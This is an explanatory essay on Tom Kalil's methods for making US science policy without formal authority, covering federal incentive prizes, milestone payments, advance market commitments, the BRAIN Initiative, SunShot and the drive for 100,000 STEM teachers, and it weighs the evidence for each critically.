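# Tom Kalil's prizes, grand challenges and convenings, and their use for AI safety and biosecurity

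## How Kalil got policy made without formal authority

Tom Kalil is an American technology-policy adviser who worked in the White House for sixteen years, under Presidents Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. From 1993 to 2001 he handled technology at the National Economic Council, a staff of 20 to 30 people that Clinton created to coordinate economic policy. He spent the next eight years at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2009 to 2017 he was a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. He then became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and he now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which works with donors on science and technology.

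Kalil told Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* that his career began when he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's losing 1988 presidential campaign. Colleagues from that campaign brought him into Clinton's. At the Clinton White House he had a desk, a phone, a computer and a business card, but no staff or budget. Under Obama he built a team of about 20, but the agencies whose help he needed still did not report to him.

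Three tools recur in Kalil's work. An incentive prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. A grand challenge is an ambitious but achievable public goal around which many organisations can arrange their work. A convening is a meeting that someone with standing, such as the president, calls to gather ideas or obtain commitments, meaning specific public promises to act. People often confuse prizes with grand challenges, partly because many prize contests have "challenge" in their names. But a prize is just one way to pursue a grand challenge, and a government can use grants or purchases instead. All three tools suited Kalil, who had no money of his own to spend, because an agency or a donor puts up the prize, and the president's standing draws attention to the goal and brings people to the meeting.

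### What OSTP can and cannot order

Congress created OSTP in 1976. Under the U.S. Code, its director advises the president, evaluates the federal research effort, helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, which assembles the president's budget) review research spending, and helps the president coordinate research programmes. None of these duties includes the authority to give agencies orders.

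OSTP influences federal spending most directly through the annual budget cycle, which Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, divides into four steps. OSTP and OMB issue a joint memorandum on research priorities. Agencies draft their budgets with OSTP's advice and send them to OMB. OSTP helps OMB check the drafts against the administration's plans. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final decisions. OSTP's own appropriation was $7.96 million in fiscal 2023, and it borrows much of its workforce. The number of fellows and staff on loan grew from about 30 to about 70 during the Obama years.

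White House staff can sometimes force an agency to comply, through its budget or by taking a dispute to more senior officials. According to a guide from MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, they seldom do, and experienced agency representatives know this and exploit it. MITRE advises staff to rely on persuasion.

Kalil could send the president a decision memo, and if the president ticked the box marked "yes", the idea had the president's backing. Much of his influence came from the president's authority. In Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)* (2023), a podcast interview, he acknowledged that few people are in that position. He advised everyone else to find somebody two or three steps from the president, or to notice that the decision they want may be made at a lower level, by a cabinet department or a congressional aide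 in their twenties.

Having no programme to run also let Kalil take up almost anything, whereas an official with a budget and a staff gets strange looks for offering opinions on somebody else's area. People in the office joked that his division, "technology and innovation", covered everything, because whatever wasn't technology was innovation.

### The policy entrepreneur

Kalil calls this kind of work policy entrepreneurship. According to *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s. It describes people inside or outside government who invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in an idea, hoping for a later return. Kalil stresses that a policy entrepreneur not only finds something the government should start or stop doing, but also builds the coalition it needs and sees it through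 to implementation. The idea can be someone else's. Kalil thinks he is better than average at getting excited about other people's ideas, a trait he says would have done him little good in academia.

Kalil described the practice in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017), an essay in the journal *Innovations*. He starts from the premise that people who do this work acquire tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on. He compares it to knowing how to ride a bicycle, rather than to a formula a student can memorise. He tries to pass some of it on in twelve maxims. The later ones, as summarised by the fundraising consultancy Helen Brown Group, concern recruiting allies, thinking of the end at the beginning, writing things down, using deadlines, preparing for standing meetings and keeping a large toolbox. A digital-education specialist who reviewed the essay on a University of Bristol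 blog highlighted "influence without authority as a job description", and found the advice solid but not earth-shattering.

Most of Kalil's maxims are obvious, and he half agrees that they are. He compares himself to Sherlock Holmes, whose deductions disappoint Watson once Holmes explains them. But Kalil kept meeting people in government who did not act on the maxims.

### From "this matters" to a list of names

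Visitors to Kalil's White House office tended to begin by telling him that their topic was extremely important. He would agree and ask what they wanted him to do, and they would say he should make it a priority. When he asked what that would look like, many couldn't answer.

So he asked them to imagine having 15 minutes in the Oval Office with a president who offers to call anyone on the planet, on a conference line if need be, provided they have a good idea. The president can direct people who work for the government and challenge others. He asked them whom the president should call and what the president should ask those people to do.

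The exercise makes people choose a problem worth a president's time and think of "the government" as particular agencies and officials. It also reveals when a plan doesn't specify who would act. Answering well takes some knowledge of what a White House can do. Kalil lists five levers: new legislation, the president's budget, action that agencies can take under existing law, the president's ability to convene people, and the recruitment of new people into government.

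After leaving the White House, Kalil developed a version that doesn't require a president. In a column for the Federation of American Scientists, he asks readers to imagine a magic laptop on which any press release they type comes true. The release needs a headline that states the goal, a few paragraphs of context, and a paragraph or two on each participant in the form "organisation A takes action B to achieve goal C". The participants might be agencies, companies, universities, foundations or skilled volunteers.

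The magic's only limit is that each organisation must plausibly be both willing and able to do what the release describes. This rules out asking a company to act directly against its shareholders' interests. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that a firm will refuse a step that would cut its share price by a fifth, and that a government that wants the step anyway has to pass a law. Inability is sometimes easier to fix, because another member of the coalition can remove the obstacle. For example, a foundation might pay for work that an agency wants to do but can't afford.

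The form also directs attention to organisations with unusual reach. Kalil's example is Walmart, which announced that it would make its supply chain greener. He recalls that it had about 180,000 suppliers, all quick to respond to its requests, so the decision did far more than a donation to an environmental charity would have.

Neither exercise tests whether C will follow from B. A well-written press release can still describe a bad policy. Kalil acknowledges that his approach carries this risk, since a person with a strong sense of what they can change may push a solution without reasonable evidence that it will work, or miss its side effects. He guards against this by consulting others first. When researchers brought him the idea behind the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to build better tools for studying the brain, he asked other scientists in late 2011 and 2012 whether the technology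 was ready and how much success would matter. He gave more weight to people who had delivered before and had not oversold their work. Where good scientists disagreed about which approach to take, he thought the government could often fund several.

### Who owns the paper

Once the actors have been identified, someone has to turn the goal into an instruction, which in government means a document. Kalil likes to say that policymakers "do things with words", as a priest does when pronouncing a couple married. A president signs an executive order, Congress passes a bill, a regulator publishes a draft rule, and a funding agency issues a request for proposals. Each document starts as a file on someone's computer, and Kalil's rule was to find out whose. People used to ask how he got lines into the State of the Union address. He did it by talking to the speechwriter, but he said in Statecraft's *Three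 Principles for Running a White House Office* that the hard part was building that relationship beforehand.

A policy staffer can waste a year by choosing the wrong document. Kalil's usual example is a new OSTP staffer who writes a report on gaps in federal research. The staffer organises workshops, drafts the text, gets every agency to clear it and puts it online. Nothing may happen after that, because a report alone doesn't commit anyone to act. Kalil didn't forbid such reports, but he wanted his staff to know from the start which decision their report would inform.

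Kalil also made it easy for people to agree to his requests. He would ask John Holdren, Obama's science adviser and Kalil's boss, to email a cabinet secretary if Kalil wrote the draft, rather than bring Holdren a problem to solve. Holdren would read the draft, add a personal line and usually send it. With agencies, Kalil asked first whether they had someone who could work on the issue, then whether they could hire someone, and finally whether they would supply a desk and a phone if the White House found them a person for free. He also let others take credit. An agency head who badly wanted to introduce the president at an event got to do it.

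Kalil puts great weight on knowing how each institution works, because what is easy differs from one to the next. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ends its projects after about four years, so roughly a quarter of its budget becomes available each year. It relies on individual programme managers to propose new programmes, so the way to get one started is to find a first-rate scientist who wants to run it and will move to Washington. The National Science Foundation supports whole fields indefinitely and will not drop physics to make room for something else, so a newcomer with an idea generally has to help it find new money.

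### The asteroid case

One of Kalil's smaller efforts shows the steps in order. He had been reading about potentially hazardous asteroids and found that NASA, which he might have expected to be "all over this", was spending rather little on them. At that stage he had only a worry that a large impact, though very unlikely, would be very bad, which was not something anyone could act on.

The more specific gaps were that astronomers had observed only a small percentage of the dangerous objects, and that nobody knew what to do if they found one on its way to Earth. NASA could work on both, and Kalil could present the job as part of its mission. He could also call Lori Garver, NASA's deputy administrator, who shared his interest and had her own slogan for it, about being smarter than the dinosaurs.

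On the magic laptop, Kalil would write roughly that NASA is putting more money into finding hazardous asteroids and working out how to respond to one. Garver's enthusiasm and the agency's mission made NASA willing, and its expertise made it mostly able. The document for a change like this would normally be NASA's budget request, on which OSTP may advise but OMB and the president decide. Kalil said NASA's leadership agreed to do more. He also said in 2019 that much work remained on both measuring the risk and knowing how to respond. He gave no figure for the increase, so it is hard to say how much his intervention added.

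### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all the accounts of how these methods worked come from Kalil or people close to him. The newsletter Statecraft, which calls his OSTP team "remarkably effective", also credits him with the idea for the publication. Nobody has compared his results with those of other White House staff who had similar access but different habits.

Kalil's best example of how the habits can be taught is Maya Shankar, who came to OSTP in her late twenties from a neuroscience postdoc. She wanted to create an American counterpart to Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. By Kalil's count, she recruited 20 behavioural scientists into government and started 60 collaborations with agencies, all without a budget. Obama signed an executive order intended to make the new unit last. Kalil also describes her as a former child violin prodigy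 and a Rhodes scholar, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the coaching.

Kalil also picked a subject, nanotechnology, that faced little opposition. In the late 1990s scientists told him about storage densities and the stiffness of new materials in gigapascals. He translated these into a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the Library of Congress, and materials stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight. Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Kalil said in 2023 had led to $38 billion of investment. The pitch was good, but Kalil told Clearer Thinking it also helped that almost nobody in government outside the science agencies had heard of nanotechnology, so there was no organised opposition. His White House colleagues were also ready to believe him because he had shown them the early web in 1993.

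Other efforts went less well. An attempt to regain a US place in flat-panel displays produced little, because Korean and Japanese firms already dominated the market and catching up might have cost more than the government was willing to spend. While Congress was working on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, rival parts of the industry fought over the bill, and any deal had to reflect all their interests, which left few serious options.

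## Incentive prizes: paying for results

Kalil got the idea of government prizes from *Longitude*, Dava Sobel's history of the rewards that the British Parliament offered in the eighteenth century for a way to measure a ship's longitude at sea. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) puts the prize money at about $5.7 million in 2022 dollars. Kalil picked up the book in the late 1990s, while working for Clinton, and wondered why the US government wasn't offering similar prizes, he recalled in the podcast interview *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)* on Hear This Idea.

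Kalil persuaded the National Academy of Engineering to study incentive prizes. The academy distinguished these, also called inducement prizes, from recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which reward past work. Kalil also helped DARPA get legal authority to offer prizes, which Congress granted in 1999. NASA and the Department of Energy got theirs in 2005.

Because Congress had explicitly allowed a few agencies to offer prizes, the others assumed that they couldn't, Kalil told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Back in government under Obama, he worked with Congress on the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which authorized every agency to offer prizes of up to $50 million. He preferred a law to an executive order because a new president who disliked prizes could revoke the order.

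Most agencies had never run a prize, so they also needed help. Kalil recruited three specialists to OSTP, one after another. One of them, Jenn Gustetic, described the effort in *Scaling Up Policy Innovations in the Federal Government*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. OMB explained what the law allowed. NASA set up a centre that ran competitions for other agencies for a fee. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services across government, launched Challenge.gov in September 2010 as a single website for federal prizes. Agencies had run about 350 prizes before 2014, nearly 700 by May 2016 and more than 840 by July 2018.

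The latest official count is over 1,600 federal competitions since 2010, according to the USA.gov page *How to participate in a federal challenge*, updated in April 2026. An older official page, *About Challenge.Gov*, gave more than 2,000. The lower figure fits the other evidence better. *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, counted 607 federal competitions from 2020 to 2025. Adding Kalil's 840 gives about 1,450, omitting only the year and a half between the two counts.

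Most federal prizes are far smaller than the law allows. Agencies ran 136 competitions in fiscal 2023, with purses totalling $173 million, but GSA's *FY23 Year in Review* puts the median purse at $200,000 and the largest at $22 million. Many competitions ask only for ideas. Health and biomedical research accounts for 178 of the 607 competitions CSET counted. The November 2025 executive order that created the Genesis Mission, which aims to use federal data for AI-driven science, lists prizes among the ways to draw in companies. The government closed Challenge.gov on March 30, 2026, according to a notice reproduced by the listings site Granted AI, and agencies now advertise their competitions on USA.gov.

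### Running a prize, step by step

Kalil's case for prizes starts from Joy's Law, the maxim that most of the smartest people work for someone else. A prize lets a sponsor reach those people without deciding in advance who should do the work or how. Two contests of the early 2000s became the standard examples. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft. DARPA's "Grand Challenge", which was a prize despite its name, offered $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005 for a driverless vehicle that could cross a long stretch of desert.

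**The problem statement.** The sponsor first has to describe the problem without dictating the solution. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who helped defence agencies write problems for student teams, found that officials' first drafts often specified the technical approach. Cristin Dorgelo, who ran contests at the X Prize Foundation before joining OSTP, told Statecraft that Kalil used to talk about a "Goldilocks level" of definition. If the problem is too vague, nobody can see what they would contribute, and if it is too narrow, it shuts out people who might have solved it another way.

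The **victory conditions** are the published test that decides who has won. For the Ansari prize, a craft had to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres carrying the equivalent of three people, then do it again within two weeks, all without government backing. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that in the ideal prize "you almost don't need judges".

Few goals are that easy to measure. The organisers of the $10 million Automotive X Prize wanted a very efficient car that was also safe and cheap to manufacture. Miles per gallon is a natural measure for petrol engines but an awkward one for hydrogen fuel cells, so a careless choice can favour one technology. Some agencies that came to Kalil with plans for a prize hadn't thought hard enough about either the problem or the test.

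**The purse.** Kalil also objected when agencies offered too little for the work involved. Dorgelo has seen a very large purse scare off people who assumed their idea couldn't be worth $30 million. There is no formula for the right amount, and the purse may be a small part of the total cost. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, quotes an expert's estimate that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 or more to run once the sponsor has paid for publicity and administration.

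The Ansari prize drew 26 teams. DARPA's first race had 15 vehicles in the final, and its second had 23. One of the main reasons to hold a prize is to attract outsiders, and there is some evidence that they help. In a study of 166 scientific problems posted on an online platform, people were more likely to solve a problem if it was far from their own field. But outsiders have to hear about the contest first, and Kalil thinks the federal government is bad at marketing. He wants agencies to work with outside organisations that can publicise their prizes.

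**Judging.** The best contests test a working device. Dorgelo ran trials in a government test tank on a New Jersey navy base, on a Michigan racetrack and in the California desert. A start-up can benefit from an independent test even if it loses, because it has few other ways to prove that its technology works. In DARPA's 2004 race, no vehicle finished, and the best went just over seven miles. The following year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won. Burt Rutan's company Scaled Composites won the Ansari prize in 2004 with SpaceShipOne.

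**After the award.** A winning prototype still needs a buyer or an investor. SpaceShipOne led to the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, and Google hired Thrun to lead its self-driving car project. Google started that project in 2009, four years after the race, though Kalil tells the story as if it followed immediately, with Google co-founder Larry Page waiting at the finish line. Dorgelo says plenty of winners have failed because nobody had planned a next step, and Kalil saw agencies make the same mistake.

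### Why a team would enter

A hypothetical team thinks it has a 20% chance of winning a $10 million prize, so the prize is worth 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million to it on average. If the project costs $3 million, the team should expect to lose $1 million.

Prestige worth $1 million to the team would fill the gap, if the team gets it whether it wins or loses. A later market for the product could also fill it, but if only the winner gets that market, it has to be worth $5 million, because the team has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Otherwise the team needs a grant or a wealthy backer.

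Real contestants seem to think roughly this way. Luciano Kay's study of the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $30 million for private missions to the Moon, found that visibility, prestige and the value of the technology mattered more to the teams than the prize money did.

Even a team with good odds has to find its $3 million before it wins anything. Grants solve this problem by paying for work in advance, whether or not it succeeds. This is called push funding, while prizes are pull funding, which pays only for results. Kalil became interested in other kinds of pull funding that suit different situations. He likes to point out that the federal government has about $2.6 trillion in loan guarantees, which are promises to pay if a borrower defaults, but hardly any promises to pay if someone succeeds.

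### Milestone payments

A milestone payment is money a developer receives for reaching an agreed intermediate goal. Suppose the sponsor in the example divides its $10 million into $1 million for an approved design, $2 million for a successful ground test and $7 million for the finished product. The team thinks it has an 80% chance of earning the first payment, a 50% chance of earning the second and a 20% chance of earning the third. Its expected income is now $0.8 million + $1 million + $1.4 million = $3.2 million, which covers the $3 million cost. Some of the money also arrives early enough to pay for later work. But the sponsor takes on some of the risk, since it could pay $3 million to a team that never finishes.

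Kalil's favourite example is NASA's agreement with SpaceX. After NASA retired the Space Shuttle, it had to pay Russia for each astronaut's trip to the International Space Station. It offered SpaceX milestone payments towards a rocket that could carry cargo, and later crew, to the station, and promised to buy rides. Kalil thinks a new company could not have raised enough money on the promise of future sales alone.

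Kalil says NASA paid about $400 million towards developing the rocket, which would have cost it $2 billion to $4 billion under its usual methods. The higher figures are estimates for a programme that never happened, so nobody can check them directly. The $400 million is only NASA's share of the development cost, so the comparison is about what taxpayers saved, which by Kalil's figures was at least 80% of the usual price.

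### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it. It suits products such as vaccines for poor countries, where the need is great but the customers have little money. For the hypothetical team, with its 20% chance of success and $3 million cost, a commitment would have to yield $15 million in profit to be worth pursuing. The developer still bears the risk that the product won't work, but knows that a working product will have a buyer.

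Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran the first one. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that agreed to supply a share of those doses for ten years would receive the same share of the fund, so 30 million doses a year would earn 15%, or $225 million. The company would receive this money as a bonus on each of the first doses it sold, on top of a price that Gavi capped at $3.50. The bonus is probably why Kalil gives the price as $7.

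Kalil describes the deal as an offer by donors to buy a vaccine if companies developed one. But the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières pointed out in a critical report that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. It was too expensive for poor countries. The economist Christopher Snyder, who studies these commitments, told the Rethink Priorities reviewers that Gavi had deliberately chosen a vaccine that was nearly ready, because the obstacle was the cost of building enough factory capacity. The deal is therefore not evidence that a promise to buy a product can get it invented.

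Kalil also told Wiblin and Harris that the commitment eliminated the usual delay of 10 to 15 years before a new vaccine reaches poor countries. Snyder and two other economists, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Levin, estimated a smaller effect. They compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, which they calculated saved about 12 million years of healthy life. Their estimate depends on the rotavirus vaccine being a fair comparison, and Kremer is not neutral, since he first proposed advance market commitments.

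Kalil's third claim, that the initiative would save seven million children over 20 years, looks much too high as a measure of what the commitment added. That would be 350,000 children a year, half of the roughly 700,000 who were dying of pneumococcal disease when the scheme began. It could be a reasonable estimate for the vaccine itself, but children would eventually have received that without the commitment. The economists' 12 million years of healthy life correspond to a few hundred thousand deaths, since a young child who dies loses decades.

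That would still be a large benefit, although critics argue the money could have done more elsewhere. Donald Light, a health-policy researcher, put the cost at $4,722 per child saved and said that extending older vaccines to more children would be cheaper. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

Another limitation, according to Snyder, is that a payment per dose rewards a very good Ebola vaccine less than a mediocre one, because a manufacturer sells few doses if its vaccine stops an outbreak quickly. He would use a fixed prize in that case.

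### What the studies found

Most of the evidence for prizes consists of famous successes like these. Kudymowa and colleagues looked for studies with a convincing comparison to what would have happened without the prize. They found only one, on Victorian farm machinery, that linked inducement prizes to more innovation.

Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas compared about 15,000 entries and nearly 2,000 awards at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual shows between 1839 and 1939 with patent records. The most useful evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of technologies on a fixed schedule, so its choice of prizes didn't simply follow whichever fields were already booming. In those years, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents, while doubling the prize money was associated with only 1% more. But over the whole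 century, most of the links between prizes and patents were not statistically significant, which the reviewers found surprising.

There is better evidence that prizes affect what researchers work on and with whom. In a sample of more than 1,600 professors, Kristjan Sigurdson compared those who took part in DARPA's 2005 race with similar professors who didn't. Over the next ten years, the participants had 31% more co-authors a year and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. Sigurdson adjusted for earlier differences between the groups, but the professors chose whether to take part, and the more sociable ones may have been more likely to enter.

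The largest study is about recognition prizes, which reward past work. Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi looked at 405 scientific prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others that had grown at the same rate over the decade before the award. Five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40% more publications and had attracted 37% more new researchers than the others. These results may not tell us much about contests like DARPA's.

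Prizes also draw in private money, although estimates of how much vary widely. Ansari entrants spent at least 10 times the purse by one estimate and 40 times by another. The reviewers' best guess is that a large prize typically attracts 2 to 10 times its value. They suspect that researchers are more likely to study successful contests.

Zorina Khan, an economic historian, regards this spending as a drawback because the sponsor pays for only one solution and the losers bear the cost of the others. Khan notes that Google got ten years of publicity from the Lunar X Prize, then cancelled it without paying anyone the $30 million. In research on the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Khan also found that sponsors never awarded most of the prizes they offered and that judges were often arbitrary. Khan thinks patents and well-functioning markets usually do better.

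The reviewers were only partly persuaded, because losing teams can learn from their work or sell what they built, and markets don't reward everything that society needs. Khan accepts that prizes may help in cases such as tropical medicines. The reviewers concluded that sponsors should consider prizes where the goal is clear but the route to it isn't, or where there is no adequate market. They also advised spending less on prize money and more on making the prize prestigious.

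### When a prize is the wrong tool

A prize can also fail because the sponsor misjudges the state of the technology. Kalil says some large prizes failed because industry was moving faster than anyone had expected. Dorgelo, who managed a $10 million genomics prize, saw this happen with gene sequencing. The contests produced some useful ways to measure progress, but companies would probably have reached the goals anyway. Goals can also be too hard. A $10 million DARPA prize for launching satellites at very short notice, which Kalil praised in his Stanford Social Innovation Review interview, later ended without a winner.

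Some agencies avoided the difficulty by running an ordinary grant competition and calling it a prize. Kalil argued against this, but he also says prizes are "certainly not a substitute" for grants and contracts. Scientists often know what question they want to answer without knowing what a successful answer would look like. In that case the rules of a prize can't specify what would win, and Kalil would have expert reviewers choose which proposals to fund.

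## Grand challenges and convenings: setting goals and collecting commitments

A prize's sponsor must be able to describe in advance what counts as winning. A grand challenge can be looser, but *Grand Challenges* (Kalil, 2012), a set of slides for a meeting of research universities, still sets some conditions. The goal should be ambitious, achievable and important to the country or the world. People should want to work on it for its own sake, and science and technology should be able to help achieve it. It should also have the same "Goldilocks" level of detail that Kalil wanted in a prize. One of his examples was the Department of Energy's aim of making electric vehicles as affordable and convenient as petrol cars by 2020.

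There also has to be a reason the goal has come within reach. "Teleportation is cool but not within reach," Kalil said in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *From Moonshots to Stagnation*. He thinks stopping illegal deforestation has become a better candidate. Small, cheap satellites now photograph the planet every day, software can spot the changes, and Norway has paid Brazil to keep its forests standing.

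The last element is a coalition in which each member has a role. Kalil's slides suggested that foundations organise their giving around a challenge and that universities build research and teaching programmes on it. Companies could sponsor prizes or promise to be early customers, investors could back start-ups, and the media could make the engineers into celebrities.

### The BRAIN Initiative

In September 2011 about 25 scientists met at an English country house to discuss how neuroscience and nanoscience could benefit each other. In the last session Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, proposed developing technology to record every signal from every neuron in a neural circuit. Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, recalls that some participants thought this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce more data than they could handle. The geneticist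 George Church replied that people had said the same about the Human Genome Project. Yuste, Church and three others drafted a proposal that evening.

Miyoung Chun of the Kavli Foundation, one of the meeting's sponsors, suggested sending it to Kalil, and comments came back the same day. Kalil, whose parents were both neuroscientists, liked the idea but spent months checking it with other experts. The resulting argument was that neuroscience lacked tools. Researchers could measure a few neurons precisely or take a fuzzy picture of the whole brain, but could do almost nothing in between. Kalil asked "why now?", meaning whether new materials and imaging methods had made better tools possible. He told Wiblin and Harris that by funding tools, the government could avoid relying on a single approach to understanding the brain.

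Building the coalition took a year and a half, and Chun did much of the work. In *Igniting the BRAIN Initiative*, Chun counts more than 1,000 phone calls and meetings with 300 scientists. About 150 people from fields including physics and computer science came to the workshops. They struggled to agree on objectives but settled on recording and controlling brain activity at scales between the single neuron and the whole brain. Kalil joined Chun at the Society for Neuroscience's 2012 conference, according to Nature's *Behind the scenes of a brain-mapping moon shot*.

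By March 2012 the White House was looking for grand challenges, and the proposal became a candidate. At a meeting that August, Kalil asked the scientists what they would need to cure schizophrenia and told them to think about mankind rather than their own labs. Yuste remembers this as the point when the discussion moved from whether to pursue the project to how to do it. OSTP then went quiet for months.

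Kalil's team and Obama's speechwriters had meanwhile reduced the proposal to "mapping the human brain". Obama used the phrase in his State of the Union address in February 2013 and said the purpose was "to unlock the answers to Alzheimer's", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) records. He launched the initiative on April 2.

The administration requested $110 million for the first year, with $50 million for DARPA, $40 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and $20 million for the National Science Foundation. Physics Today's *White House unveils brain research initiative* also lists the private pledges: $60 million a year from the Allen Institute for Brain Science, $30 million a year from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, $4 million a year for ten years from Kavli, and a total of $28 million from the Salk Institute. IEEE Spectrum's *The U.S. BRAIN Initiative Boldly Begins*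 puts private funding for 2014 at $122 million. That figure is the sum of the four pledges, so it seems to count all of Salk's money in a single year. The Allen, Hughes and Salk institutes already studied the brain, so they would probably have spent some of this money anyway.

NIH then gave the planning to an independent committee led by the neuroscientists Cori Bargmann and Bill Newsome. Yuste was sad to be left out, but thought the people who had proposed the programme should not control it. The committee's plan, *BRAIN 2025*, emphasised tools for the first five years and discoveries for the next five.

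Some observers doubted that this was a grand challenge. *Head start*, a Nature editorial from November 2013, said other scientists had rightly rejected the original aim of measuring every neuron in the human brain, but nothing as definite as a Moon landing had replaced it. The editorial warned that the lack of a definite goal could make political support hard to keep. It contrasted BRAIN with Europe's Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the human brain within ten years. The European project ended in 2023 without doing so. BRAIN's vaguer goal let researchers pursue whatever worked, but it also made success hard to judge.

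By 2017, Yuste reported, BRAIN was funding more than 400 laboratories, which had produced over 260 publications. In *The BRAIN Initiative*, a podcast interview from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, Newsome said that the "parts list" of known brain cells had "just exploded", largely thanks to methods that analyse cells one at a time. *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai 2024) calls the first decade a "remarkable success". Neither is a neutral judge, since Newsome helped plan the initiative and John Ngai runs NIH's part of it. The longer parts list is a real result, and the kind that the scientists had proposed to pursue, but it is still a long way from the answers to Alzheimer's.

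### SunShot

SunShot is much easier to judge. The Department of Energy launched it in February 2011 to cut the total cost of solar energy by 75% by the end of the decade, so that solar could compete without subsidies. For large power plants, this meant about $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, according to the department's *The SunShot Initiative*.

In September 2017 the department announced that the average price from large plants had reached 6 cents, three years early. The 2010 price was 28 cents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump makes progress on Obama solar goals three years ahead of schedule*, so the price had fallen by 79%. Smaller systems had not yet met their 2020 targets. Home solar cost 16 cents and commercial solar 11 cents, while Wagman (2017), in *SunShot Price Targets Are Hit Three Years Early*, gives the targets as 10 and 8 cents.

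It is harder to say how much of the fall SunShot caused. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) attributes it mainly to lower prices for solar panels, which trade on a world market and would probably have become much cheaper without SunShot. Local costs, such as labour, permits and finding customers, had proved harder to reduce.

### Turning an event into a deadline

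A goal like SunShot's belongs to one department, which has a budget for it. When the work instead depended on organisations outside government, Kalil used some of his meetings as what he calls an artificial deadline to get them to act.

Kalil's staff first got an event onto the president's calendar. One of the team's mottos was "The schedule is your friend", because a date let them tell people that something had to be finished for the president. They started by asking whom the president should call, and spent the time before the event asking each organisation what it was prepared to do. The White House could then announce all the commitments together at the event.

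The White House Science Fair worked this way. Obama thought that if Super Bowl winners got to visit the White House, the winners of science fairs and robotics competitions should too. Kalil's team used the children's visit to collect commitments to science education from around the country.

A deadline can also force the White House to act. Kalil had to organise NetDay, a volunteer drive to connect schools to the internet, at the last minute because President Clinton had decided to announce it in person, wrongly believing that somebody had already arranged it.

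### The drive for 100,000 teachers

The best-documented set of Obama-era commitments began when Obama called in his 2011 State of the Union address for 100,000 new teachers of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) within ten years. A network called 100Kin10 formed to organise the response. Its founder, Talia Milgrom-Elcott, writes in Brookings' *Rising to the challenge of providing all students with high-quality STEM education* that 28 organisations made commitments in the first year. After five years 100Kin10 had more than 280 members and pledges of over $90 million, and had trained more than 30,000 teachers, according to *Advancing STEM Education* by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the foundation that first developed the network.

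In November 2021, 100Kin10 announced that it had passed its goal, with more than 108,000 teachers. It told Times Higher Education that its members had increased their output of STEM teachers by over 70% on average (*US universities hit science teacher training goal*, 2021).

100Kin10 kept the count itself. Bellwether Education Partners, a consultancy that 100Kin10 hired to evaluate its work, reviewed the method and confirmed the number, according to Will (2022), *They Recruited 100,000 STEM Teachers. Now They're Setting Their Sights Even Higher*. Bellwether's broader evaluation, *100Kin10*, relied on documents and 40 interviews with members, teachers and students. Most of their comments were positive, but Bellwether acknowledges that its study can't prove the network caused the changes they described.

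A count of trained teachers doesn't show how many would have trained anyway, and the number trained nationally has fallen. *Supporting and expanding the K-12 STEM teacher pipeline* (Hansen, 2025) summarises a panel at which the education researcher Tuan Nguyen said that the country used to produce about 33,000 STEM teachers a year, and that this had fallen by a third by 2022. At 22,000 to 33,000 a year, the country would have trained between 220,000 and 330,000 in a decade. If both counts define a STEM teacher in the same way, 100Kin10's members trained a third to a half of them.

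The network kept its promise by its own count, but the national supply shrank. It might have shrunk more without the network, but nobody has made that comparison. It is also unclear how many of the 108,000 are still teaching. When Will asked about this, Milgrom-Elcott answered, "No, we don't. No one does." The country has no system for tracking teachers who change states or move to a charter school. The network's next goal is to train and retain 150,000 teachers.

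### Why organisations agree, and when they won't

Publicity is one reason organizations make commitments. Western Governors University, a member of 100Kin10, found that the prestige of a national effort helped it recruit people with technical backgrounds.

Kalil puts more weight on organisations knowing that others will act too. People used to tell him they felt they were fighting a forest fire with an eyedropper. He gives the example of a campaign volunteer who can knock on only a hundred doors, which seems worthwhile because other volunteers are knocking on the rest. The White House can give each organisation the same assurance by announcing everyone's part at once.

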